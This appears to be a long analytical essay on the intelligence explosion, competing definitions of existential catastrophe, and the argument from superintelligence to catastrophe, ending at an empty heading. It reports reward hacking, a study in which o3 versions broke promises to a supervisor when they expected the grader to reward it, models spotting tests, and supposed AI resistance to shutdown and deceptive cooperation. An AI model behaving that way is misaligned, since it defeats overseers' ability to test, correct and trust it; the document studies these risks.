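Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Cotra (2026) explains its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

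In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less confident. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

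On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about where the research is heading and the earlier statement is about a single model.

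The announcement is therefore partly a forecast. The people making it can see the redacted evidence, so it is more informative than an outsider's guess, but it adds no new public measurement. The threshold also requires only that progress has doubled in speed, so a company could meet it and then see progress level off.

### What has been measured

Measurements now support the claim that AI can speed up AI research, and they are the best evidence for the weak version. They are uncertain and come from one company, but they are direct measurements of the process, whereas in 2010 Chalmers could support it only with an analogy. The weak version also predicts much faster progress once AI does most of the research, and that is still a forecast. The talk abstract *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but takes seriously the idea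 that self-improvement could change models quickly enough to matter for safety.

The strong version of the hypothesis remains speculative because we cannot infer r from METR's figures. The pace of progress could have doubled because AI took over more of the work, even as each new discovery became harder to make. In that case, the acceleration would fade once AI was doing all the work. Cotra notes that, by naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

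To estimate r from a company's records, an outsider would need to know how much research effort went into its algorithms, how much more efficient they became, and how this relationship changed over several doublings. Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress would help, but they are among the figures it redacted. These records would not show whether machines can become as superior to people as people are to mice, since nobody has a scale for measuring that gap.

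## What counts as an existential catastrophe

The debate over the intelligence explosion is about how fast machines could improve. Whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe is a separate question, and the philosophers who defined the term did so without reference to machines. Their definitions all include an asteroid impact that kills everyone, but they differ on whether to include a dictatorship that might last forever.

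### Four definitions

The term "existential risk" comes from Bostrom (2002). *Existential Risks* sorts dangers by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and how badly (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He counted a lifetime in prison, as well as death, as a terminal outcome for one person. So from the start the definition covered futures in which people survive but lose most of what they could have had.

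In 2013 Bostrom added the words "premature" and "desirable" to his definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, quote the new version, in which an existential risk threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom had already written in 2002 that running out of usable energy in the very distant future may be the best ending anyone can hope for, and that it would be misleading to call this an existential risk. His first definition did not exclude such an ending, but "premature" does. "Desirable" makes clear that only potential worth keeping matters, so a humanity that lost only its ability to build torture chambers would not have suffered an existential catastrophe.

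Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and defined an existential risk as a risk that threatens this. His definition does not mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left.

Ord also defined existential catastrophe, whereas Bostrom had defined only existential risk. People often confuse the two. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* cites a paper that gives each pandemic a 1 in 10,000 chance of "causing an existential risk", presumably meaning an existential catastrophe. A risk can exist even when the catastrophe is impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential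 risk at the time because people had to decide with the knowledge they had.

Five years before his book appeared, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague at Oxford, defined an existential catastrophe without using the word "potential". Their definition was an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is.

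Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted to fix a flaw they saw in Bostrom's definition. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. If this doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out just the kind of event that people should try to avoid. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the supposedly permanent loss wasn't permanent. They concluded that "potential isn't binary". The takeover destroys most of the hope for a good future, and the definition should let us count that loss without waiting to see whether humanity escapes.

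### Premature, permanent, drastic, potential

Each of the main words in Bostrom's definition raises a difficulty. Bostrom includes "premature" because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only when the universe runs down. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that extinction as such therefore can't be the catastrophe. Extinction is premature if it cuts off a future that humanity could otherwise have had, so even an extinction a million years from now could be premature.

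Whether an extinction counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on who dies out. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Bostrom wrote that if people evolved or altered themselves until they were no longer the same biological species, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe". Ord uses "humanity" to include any new moral agents that people create. Greaves suggests "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", which also requires that the successors can feel. On all these views, replacement by machines would not automatically be an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* classifies the end of the biological species as existential, but on the stated assumption that no successor would carry on what was valuable.

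The word "permanent" separates existential catastrophes from disasters that humanity can recover from. Bostrom's examples of endurable disasters include a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, both of which he called extremely horrible.

When a disaster happens, nobody can observe whether the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a low estimated chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible, and that failure to recover by some date does not prove recovery impossible. Anyone who calls a loss permanent has to explain why recovery would remain impossible. Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return. If carbon emissions this century make a fatal climate inevitable several centuries later, the catastrophe happens this century, possibly before anyone notices.

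Greaves uses an unrealistic case to test whether an existential catastrophe must be permanent. A powerful sadist creates and tortures more people this century than are expected to live after 2200. The sadist then dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal. The loss of value could be as great as in extinction, but it would be over by 2200. Greaves is inclined to exclude the case because the dangers people worry about would reduce value across the whole future. Excluding it keeps attention on those dangers and does not imply that the suffering is any less bad.

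Ord deliberately left the threshold for "drastic" vague, writing only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Convergence Analysis would make this explicit by requiring the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential. A permanent loss of a third would then not count, although it might be worse than anything in recorded history. Greaves considers 90 per cent a suitable threshold but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She doesn't regard this vagueness as a fault, because the concept itself is vague in the same way.

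"Potential" is the hardest of the four words. Greaves considers three ways to make it precise:

- **The value of the best future that is still possible.** A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling would then leave humanity's potential almost untouched, because the best future would still be possible. Taken strictly, even extinction might destroy nothing, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom.
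- **The value people could expect if humanity behaved as well as it could.** This leaves out many of the futures that people fear most, such as permanent dictatorship, because those are futures in which humanity behaves badly.
- **Expected value.** This turns Ord's definition of 2020 into the one he had proposed with Cotton-Barratt, and Greaves prefers it.

She admits her argument is not watertight, and the third reading loses part of the ordinary meaning of "potential". A gifted student who will almost certainly drop out has great potential but poor prospects. Similarly, a humanity that could flourish but will probably waste its chances has more potential than expected value. Convergence Analysis treats keeping potential but failing to use it as a separate problem from losing it.

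### Extinction and global catastrophe

A global catastrophe is a disaster that does serious damage around the world. Most definitions set a minimum number of deaths. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, mention the loss of a tenth of humanity as one threshold, and note that most definitions include the Black Death. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets a much lower threshold: either several million deaths, which the Second World War exceeded many times over, or severe disruption of the global order.

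Existential catastrophe, human extinction and global catastrophe often go together, but each can happen without the other two:

| Event | Global catastrophe | Human extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plague kills a tenth of humanity, and the survivors recover | Yes | No | No |
| Over a million years, people evolve into a different species that lives at least as well | No | Yes | No |
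| Humanity peacefully and irrevocably gives up further technological progress | No | No | Yes, if it could have done far better |

The last case comes from Ord, who compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child. Nobody suffers at first, but the long-term result for the child may be catastrophic.

This case also shows a problem with the usual practice of treating existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* follows that practice and quotes Ord's definition. But progress could end quietly, without killing anyone or disrupting anything, so by that paper's criteria it could be an existential risk without being a global catastrophic one.

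*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* avoids the problem by dividing existential risk from AI into the risk of permanent loss after a global catastrophe and the risk of permanent loss without one. If the chance of a global catastrophe from AI is 10 per cent, and humanity would then have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding every permanent loss, the first part is 2 percentage points. The second part covers other paths to permanent loss. For example, people might hand over one decision after another to machines until they could no longer take any of them back. An estimate based only on disasters would leave this part out.

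### Bostrom's four classes

In 2013 Bostrom also sorted existential catastrophes into four classes, which Cremer and Kemp summarise. The classes depend on "technological maturity", by which he meant the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature.

- **Human extinction.** Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation.** Humanity survives but never gets there, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or stops advancing.
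- **Flawed realization.** Humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is irredeemably bad, such as under a repressive world government that nobody can remove.
- **Subsequent ruination.** Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

These replaced Bostrom's 2002 categories of "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers", which he had defined partly by whether humanity developed into "posthumanity", a condition far beyond present human abilities. Ord's simpler list consists of a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation can't escape from a terrible form. It doesn't use a technological milestone, although he agrees that merely locking in the present state of the world could be an existential catastrophe.

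Bostrom's classes are therefore less neutral about technology than his definition. If technological maturity requires a singularity, permanent stagnation could even include never reaching one. But none of the definitions given by Bostrom, Ord, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves mention AI, superintelligence or the speed of change. Superintelligence is only a possible cause of existential catastrophe. When Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly die out, he put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. His list also includes engineered viruses and asteroids. One of Greaves's examples is climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

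An existential catastrophe can also be slow. Bostrom's whimpers would unfold gradually, and Convergence Analysis cites a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which there may be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. Every main sense of "singularity", by contrast, involves either rapid change or superhuman minds. Someone who understands both terms would take them to refer to different things, so the two ideas are distinct by the test of meaning.

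### Judging by results or by prospects

Greaves distinguishes between judging an event by what actually follows and judging it by what could be expected at the time. The two judgments can differ, as when a bad investment decision happens to pay off. If we judge by what actually follows, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large part of the future's value. She measures that value by what humanity would lose if it went extinct immediately and painlessly.

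If an event's results determine whether it is an existential catastrophe, then helping a stranger across the road could be one. The help slightly changes whom the stranger meets, and eventually which people are born, and one of those people might found a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds this a little strange but harmless. Refusing to help might just as easily have led to a dictatorship, so the definition gives nobody a reason to refuse.

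Counting only the harm that belongs to the event itself, as the deaths in a tsunami belong to the tsunami, would exclude such cases. It would also exclude extinction and permanent dictatorship, because most of their harm lies in the future. Another way to exclude such cases is to count only harm that people could have predicted. Greaves thinks that anyone who does this may as well judge the event by its prospects, meaning its expected value.

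Her test for prospects compares the fall in expected value that the event would cause with the fall that immediate extinction would cause. The event is an existential catastrophe if the first fall is more than some large fraction of the second, such as 90 per cent.

Expected value depends on probabilities, and people disagree about those. If the probabilities are a person's own opinions, whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on that person's mood. Greaves gives the example of a bad day or a tingle in the little finger, either of which might make someone much gloomier about humanity's future without being a catastrophe. She prefers to use the probabilities that the available evidence supports.

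Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, which do not depend on what anyone knows. If the laws of physics fix everything in advance, the actual future always had a probability of 1. In another sense, a fair coin still has an even chance of landing heads, and the Cuban missile crisis had some chance of ending in nuclear war, which President Kennedy put at between one in three and even. But measuring such chances requires choosing a level of description, and Greaves thinks this makes the definition too complicated.

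When expected value is judged by the available evidence, it can collapse because people learn of a catastrophe that has already happened. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world, and only its inner circle knows that its AI technology has made it impossible to overthrow. Years later everyone else finds out. Judged by the public's evidence, expected value collapses on the day of the discovery, even though the catastrophe happened at the takeover. Greaves deals with this by asking what an event would cause, rather than what it would reveal. The discovery causes no further loss of freedom, so it isn't an existential catastrophe.

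### A regime with an even chance of lasting for ever

A hypothetical case shows how much the definitions differ. A regime takes over the world, and a century later the people will attempt one revolt, with a 50 per cent chance of success. If the revolt fails, the regime will last forever.

Suppose a free future is worth 100, and extinction and permanent rule by the regime are each worth 0. A century of tyranny reduces the value of a free future by 2, so a future in which the revolt succeeds is worth 98. Before the takeover, people give it a 2 per cent chance, so the expected value of the future is almost 99. After the takeover, the revolt has a 50 per cent chance of success, so the expected value falls to 49, a loss of just over 50 per cent.

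| An existential catastrophe is ... | The takeover, if the revolt later fails | The takeover, if the revolt later succeeds | The failure of the revolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| human extinction | No | No | No |
| the loss of most of the future's value, judged by results | Yes | No | Yes |
| the loss of the best future still possible | No | No | Yes |
| the loss of more than 50 per cent of expected value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
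| the loss of more than 90 per cent of expected value | No | No | Yes |

Under the extinction definition, nothing in the story counts as an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a similar regime that lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. They object that the extinction definition places the catastrophe at the eruption, although the worst damage was done long before.

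With a threshold of 50 per cent, a failed revolt means two existential catastrophes a century apart, because the takeover destroys half of the expected value and the failure destroys the rest. If the revolt succeeds, expected value roughly doubles. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a large gain of this kind an "existential eucatastrophe", using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

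Bostrom's definition doesn't settle whether the takeover counts, because the loss may or may not be permanent. Ord's seems to exclude it, since half is more than "very little". Greaves's preferred definition requires a "permanent loss" of a large fraction of expected value. If "permanent" depends on what actually happens, a successful revolt would mean that the takeover was never a catastrophe, and the problem Cotton-Barratt and Ord set out to solve would return. "Permanent" must therefore mean that the loss, as judged at the time, stretches across the whole future.

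The result also depends on whose evidence is used. If the rulers secretly know that the revolt will fail, then on their evidence the takeover has destroyed everything and passes even the 90 per cent threshold, but on the public's evidence it has destroyed only half.

Whether an event counts also depends on how likely people thought it was beforehand. Suppose they had given the takeover a 40 per cent chance instead of 2. The expected value beforehand would have been about 80, so a fall to 49 would be a loss of only 38 per cent. The same takeover, with the same results, would miss the 50 per cent threshold because people had thought it more likely. Greaves discusses the extreme version of this problem, in which the takeover has already happened and so causes no further fall. One answer she suggests is to use the probabilities from before the event. This works for past events, but it leaves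 open how long before the event to take them.

All the definitions except extinction give people a strong reason to prevent the takeover, so the choice between them may not affect what anyone should do, but it does affect forecasts. Suppose three people agree that the takeover has a 2 per cent chance of happening this century and that the revolt would come in the next. They differ only in how they define an existential catastrophe. The one who uses expected value with a 50 per cent threshold would put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 2 per cent. The one who judges by results would say 1 per cent, and the one who uses a 90 per cent threshold would say zero.

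### Contested values and the case for "extinction"

Cremer and Kemp object that these definitions depend on values that many people do not share. Bostrom's classes include both extinction in a nuclear war and a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. They suspect that most people would not consider these equally bad.

Defenders can reply that the later definitions do not require anyone to do so. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever we care about. A person who thinks the peaceful billion years would be nearly as good as any possible future can accept their definition and still conclude that no catastrophe has happened.

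Cremer and Kemp object that neutral wording can hide a writer's values. They also think Ord's plan for humanity is circular. Ord wants to reduce existential risk to a low level first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp argue that people can't tell which risks threaten their potential until they have decided what that potential is.

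They largely answer this objection themselves by granting that almost nobody wants to live in a nuclear winter and that an asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good options. People can prevent such disasters without first agreeing on an ideal future. The objection is stronger when applied to stagnation, because people who disagree about the ideal also disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

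Cremer and Kemp also complain that the definitions are too vague for a repeatable risk assessment, because they do not specify how much value must be lost or how likely the loss must be to last. The case of the regime supports this complaint. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observed in 2015 that the definitions they compared agree much of the time. This holds for asteroids, but in many AI scenarios people survive but lose control, and the definitions often disagree about those cases. Forecasters could remove much of the confusion by stating their threshold and whether they judge by results or by prospects.

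Cremer and Kemp would go further and have some researchers study how likely extinction and global catastrophes are, while others study how bad extinction would be and which forms of society are worth wanting. This division would help because a person can estimate the chance of extinction without deciding how bad it would be, which is also an open question. Greaves notes that some philosophers doubt extinction would be enormously bad, for example because they give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, or because humans do so much harm to other animals.

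Swoboda and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy for the debate about AI, which is to use "existential risk" primarily to mean the risk of extinction. They recognise that philosophers use the term more broadly, but they find that the public discussion is mostly about extinction. Journalists already tend to read the term this way. Cremer and Kemp report that the media repeatedly present Ord's one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. His figure also covers collapse and dystopia, so his estimate for extinction alone can't be higher and is probably lower.

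Readers do misunderstand the broad term, but that doesn't make the narrow meaning better. The term "extinction risk" already exists and is easily understood. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended it in 2015 for this reason, and so does Convergence Analysis. If "existential risk" came to mean the same thing, there would be no name for the wider group of permanent losses. That would be a serious gap in the debate about AI, where one of the main fears is that people will survive, perhaps in comfort, with no say in what happens next. It is better to keep the broad meaning and write "extinction" when that is what the writer means.

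## The argument from a singularity to an existential catastrophe

A singularity could turn out well or badly, so people who expect it to end in an existential catastrophe need an argument. The best-known one comes from Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014):

1. An intelligence explosion will produce a superintelligence.
2. The superintelligence will be powerful enough to decide humanity's future.
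3. A superintelligence can have almost any final goal.
4. Almost any final goal gives it reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown.
5. People will not be able to correct it in time.
6. Therefore, an existential catastrophe is likely.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is a means to something else, as money is for most people.

The word "likely" in the conclusion is justified only if the premises are very probable. If each of the five has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, there is a 33 per cent chance that all five are true. If each has a 50 per cent chance, that falls to 3 per cent. Two people who find every premise plausible can therefore reach probabilities that differ by a factor of ten.

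The first premise is the singularity hypothesis, which remains speculative in its strong form. The later premises may require only a weaker version, since a system could be dangerous even if its advantage over people were smaller than people's advantage over mice.

### The power to decide humanity's future

Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a summary of his chapter on the subject for an online reading group, reports that in the historical cases he considered, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Whether such a lead is decisive depends on how fast the technology improves. If some measure of AI ability doubles every year, a project that is six months ahead has 1.4 times the ability of its rival. If it doubles every month, the project has 64 times the ability.

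Paul Christiano objected, in a guest contribution to the same post, that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate anyone, because their owners gain more by selling them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader replied that the team could steal resources, or defeat only the armies that stood in its way. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would seize the team's assets. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in ability could be decisive, especially if it took the world by surprise.

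Christiano's figure now looks too high, because the leading AI companies spend far more than a billion dollars a year. A company that spends $100 billion a year would reach the same total with a hundredfold increase. His point about selling still holds. As Katja Grace notes, AI could surpass all of humanity in total ability without any single AI having a decisive advantage, because different owners would control the copies. In that case, the premise requires the copies to cooperate against their owners.

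Readers of the post also argued about the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Some pointed out that disease and large numbers of local allies helped the Spaniards. Another replied that an AI could recruit human allies too. The conquests show that a small group can take over a much larger society, but the Aztecs and Incas had never met anything like the Spaniards, whereas governments have been reading warnings about AI for years.

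### Orthogonality

The third premise, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, is that a mind could have nearly any combination of intelligence and final goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence for this purpose as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. This skill can be used for any end, so a superintelligence could care only about calculating the digits of pi or making paperclips. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long.

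The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, while the conclusion of the argument is about what is likely. The forum post *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* complains that writers on AI risk defend the claim about possibility and then rely on the claim about likelihood. This gap is serious because developers choose the training methods and materials, so nobody will pick an AI's goals at random from all possible goals.

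Bostrom partly anticipated the complaint. He thought a superintelligence devoted to calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare, because the first goal is much simpler. He wrote this before large language models, which learn a great deal about human values from text. But a system can know what people value without sharing those values, so the gap in the argument remains until there is evidence about the goals that training produces.

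### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis but argue that they cannot be combined, because "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep deciding which battles matter.

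If both premises are about general intelligence, they think the orthogonality thesis fails, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and a superintelligence should be better at this than people are. If both are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the system would be dangerous. A chess program plays superbly but has no information about anything outside the board, so it can't plot to take over the world. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the wider situation, and they see no reason why it wouldn't then consider its own goals too.

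Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. Believers in the classic argument expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first thought but not the second.

The mathematician Olle Häggström answered them within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that the program could consider both thoughts, but that considering a thought is different from accepting it. If "important" means important for the program's own goal, the second thought is false, and a more intelligent program is less likely to believe it. If "important" means something else, such as preventing suffering, the program may agree that the thought is true and still pursue its goal.

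Häggström also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. An AI that wants paperclips and wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead must compare the two goals by some standard. Its current standard is the number of paperclips, and switching would usually result in fewer of them. There are exceptions, for example if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI switched, and promised to provide a huge number of them if it did.

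Häggström admits that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal. The reply would fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them, and discovering them compels a mind to act on them. He is sceptical that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out. Even if they did, people might not be safe. If pleasure were the only thing that mattered, a superintelligence might be morally required to replace people with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

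The idea that moral knowledge compels obedience is weaker than it sounds, as the philosopher Leonard Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motive to avoid it. Dung asks how they would describe a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. They usually say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements. They could say the same of an AI that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone, but the AI would be just as dangerous.

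In their review in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini add that people have threatened large parts of humanity without the self-examination that Müller and Cannon expect of a general intelligence. If general intelligence and dangerous goals often go together in people, they could go together in AI. They also show that the argument doesn't need the word "intelligence", because it can refer directly to abilities that help a system gain power, such as inventing weapons, making money and spreading misinformation.

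This answers the charge of ambiguity. The argument requires only that a single system could have all these abilities, including the ability to reflect, and still keep a harmful goal. Müller and Cannon have given no reason to think this impossible. Their better point is that people change their goals on reflection, so a very capable AI might too. Dung replies that people rarely revise basic drives such as the need for food, and that AI goals may resemble those drives. He may be right, but whether an AI would change its goals depends on how developers build it, and a definition of intelligence can't settle that.

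### Instrumental convergence

The fourth premise is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same means. An agent can usually do more to achieve its goal if it still exists, still has the goal, thinks better, and has better technology and more resources. Even an AI with a modest goal may use a lot of resources. For example, an AI that aims to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more and more resources to check the count, if checking did not set back anything else it cared about.

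Some items on Bostrom's list could be right even if others are wrong. Bales and colleagues cite Peter Salib, who argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals. If so, the AI would face the same kind of problem with its successor that people face with AI, and its tendency to preserve its goals would make an intelligence explosion less likely. The explosion could still happen if a company ran the improvement process. Bales and colleagues also cite Dmitri Gallow, who found that some of the proposed instrumental goals are plausibly convergent and others are not.

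Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also question how strong these reasons are. Nation states seek power without obliterating every competitor, perhaps partly because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. An AI that wanted power might likewise care enough about people not to destroy them.

A defender can reply that states also hold back because war would harm them too, and that a superintelligence with no serious rivals would have less reason for restraint. This reply relies on the second premise, so the fourth premise is much weaker if the superintelligence lacks a decisive advantage. A little concern for people might prevent extinction but not an existential catastrophe. If a superintelligence kept people comfortable on a small reserve and used everything else for its own purposes, humanity would survive but lose most of its potential.

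Both theses about goals assume that AI systems will have goals. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks developers can and should build advanced AI without them. Bales and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who expects goals to appear because systems that pursue them are useful for complicated tasks. Developers may build such systems on purpose, or training for those tasks may produce goals that nobody planned.

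### The goals that training produces

Most leading models undergo reinforcement learning. Dung sees this as some evidence for orthogonality, because developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward they specify, however silly. One program, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. Dung leaves open whether developers could train the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs with an equally wide range of rewards.

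A correct reward is not enough either. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It also learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. During training, nobody could have told from its behaviour whether it was collecting shields for protection or for their own sake.

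*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell such motives apart in a language model. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether a model was doing what its developers intended or whatever would earn a reward from the grader, the automatic process that scores its answers. The two usually coincide, so the researchers had to separate them.

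Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

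| How often the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference changed the rate of promise-breaking by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. Most of the later difference arose because the rate fell to 9 per cent when the model learned that honesty would score well. Otherwise, the late version broke the promise about as often as it had before seeing any documents. Its honesty depended largely on what it expected the grader to reward. Across 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while their choices between other authorities changed much less.

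Another experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. The documents shifted the original model's behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for a version that had learned to cheat on tests for reward.

These experiments are good evidence that training can produce a goal the developers did not intend, and that more training can strengthen it. They don't show that the goal could be almost anything. Seeking high scores is a predictable result of training on scores, which makes it easier to look for than an interest in paperclips. The o3 versions had no safety training, so released models may behave differently. The experiments also didn't measure whether the models wanted resources or would resist shutdown. Højmark and colleagues suggest that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize control of the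 reward process, but this is a prediction.

### Correction before it is too late

The fifth premise follows partly from the fourth. If an AI has reason to preserve itself and its goals, it has reason to stop people from switching it off or retraining it. While it is too weak to succeed, its best plan may be to cooperate. Bostrom warned that such an AI could behave well while this served its goal, then act against people once it expected to do better without them. Good behaviour in tests would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave with more power.

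Many people find this too pessimistic, since developers work through a long series of weaker models and can fix problems as they appear. Companies also have a commercial interest in not causing a disaster. Swoboda and colleagues call the popular form of this objection the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. The argument's strength depends on whether a checkpoint would reveal the problem.

The work on o3 supports both sides. The researchers detected a motive that ordinary behaviour would have hidden, so good tests can reveal more than the pessimists suggest. But models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In one example, the researchers told OpenAI's gpt-5.5 what the grader and the users each preferred, and it took the contrast for a test and wrote the code that users wanted. Højmark and colleagues also warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach a reward-seeker more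 about what graders reward, without changing its motive.

### What the singularity contributes

An intelligence explosion would make the second and fifth premises much more plausible. It could turn a small lead into a decisive one and leave people only weeks to notice and correct a bad goal. If the system went from harmless to unstoppable between two rounds of testing, people would have no chance to try again after a failure.

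An intelligence explosion does not make an AI's goals bad. Yudkowsky's career illustrates this. As Thorstad recounts, he founded the Singularity Institute to bring the singularity about sooner, and in 2001 he called reaching it as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life". He still expected an explosion when he later warned of extinction, but he had changed his mind about what goals a superintelligence would have and how hard it would be to give it different ones.

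Bales and colleagues therefore treat power-seeking and the singularity hypothesis as separate reasons to fear catastrophe. The hypothesis is one of several reasons to expect AI systems that could gain power if they sought it. Each could also lead to the other, since people might start an intelligence explosion that produces a power-seeking AI, or a power-seeking AI might start one to improve itself.

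Thorstad describes how the argument weakens if the singularity hypothesis is false. Slower progress gives rival projects time to catch up and people time to learn and react. It is also harder to explain how weaker systems could cause so large a catastrophe. Even using every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe, so showing that AI could hack banks or misfire missiles isn't enough. And if the danger is distant, today's safety research may not apply to the systems that eventually matter. These are demands for better arguments, which some accounts of catastrophe without an intelligence explosion may provide.

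### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

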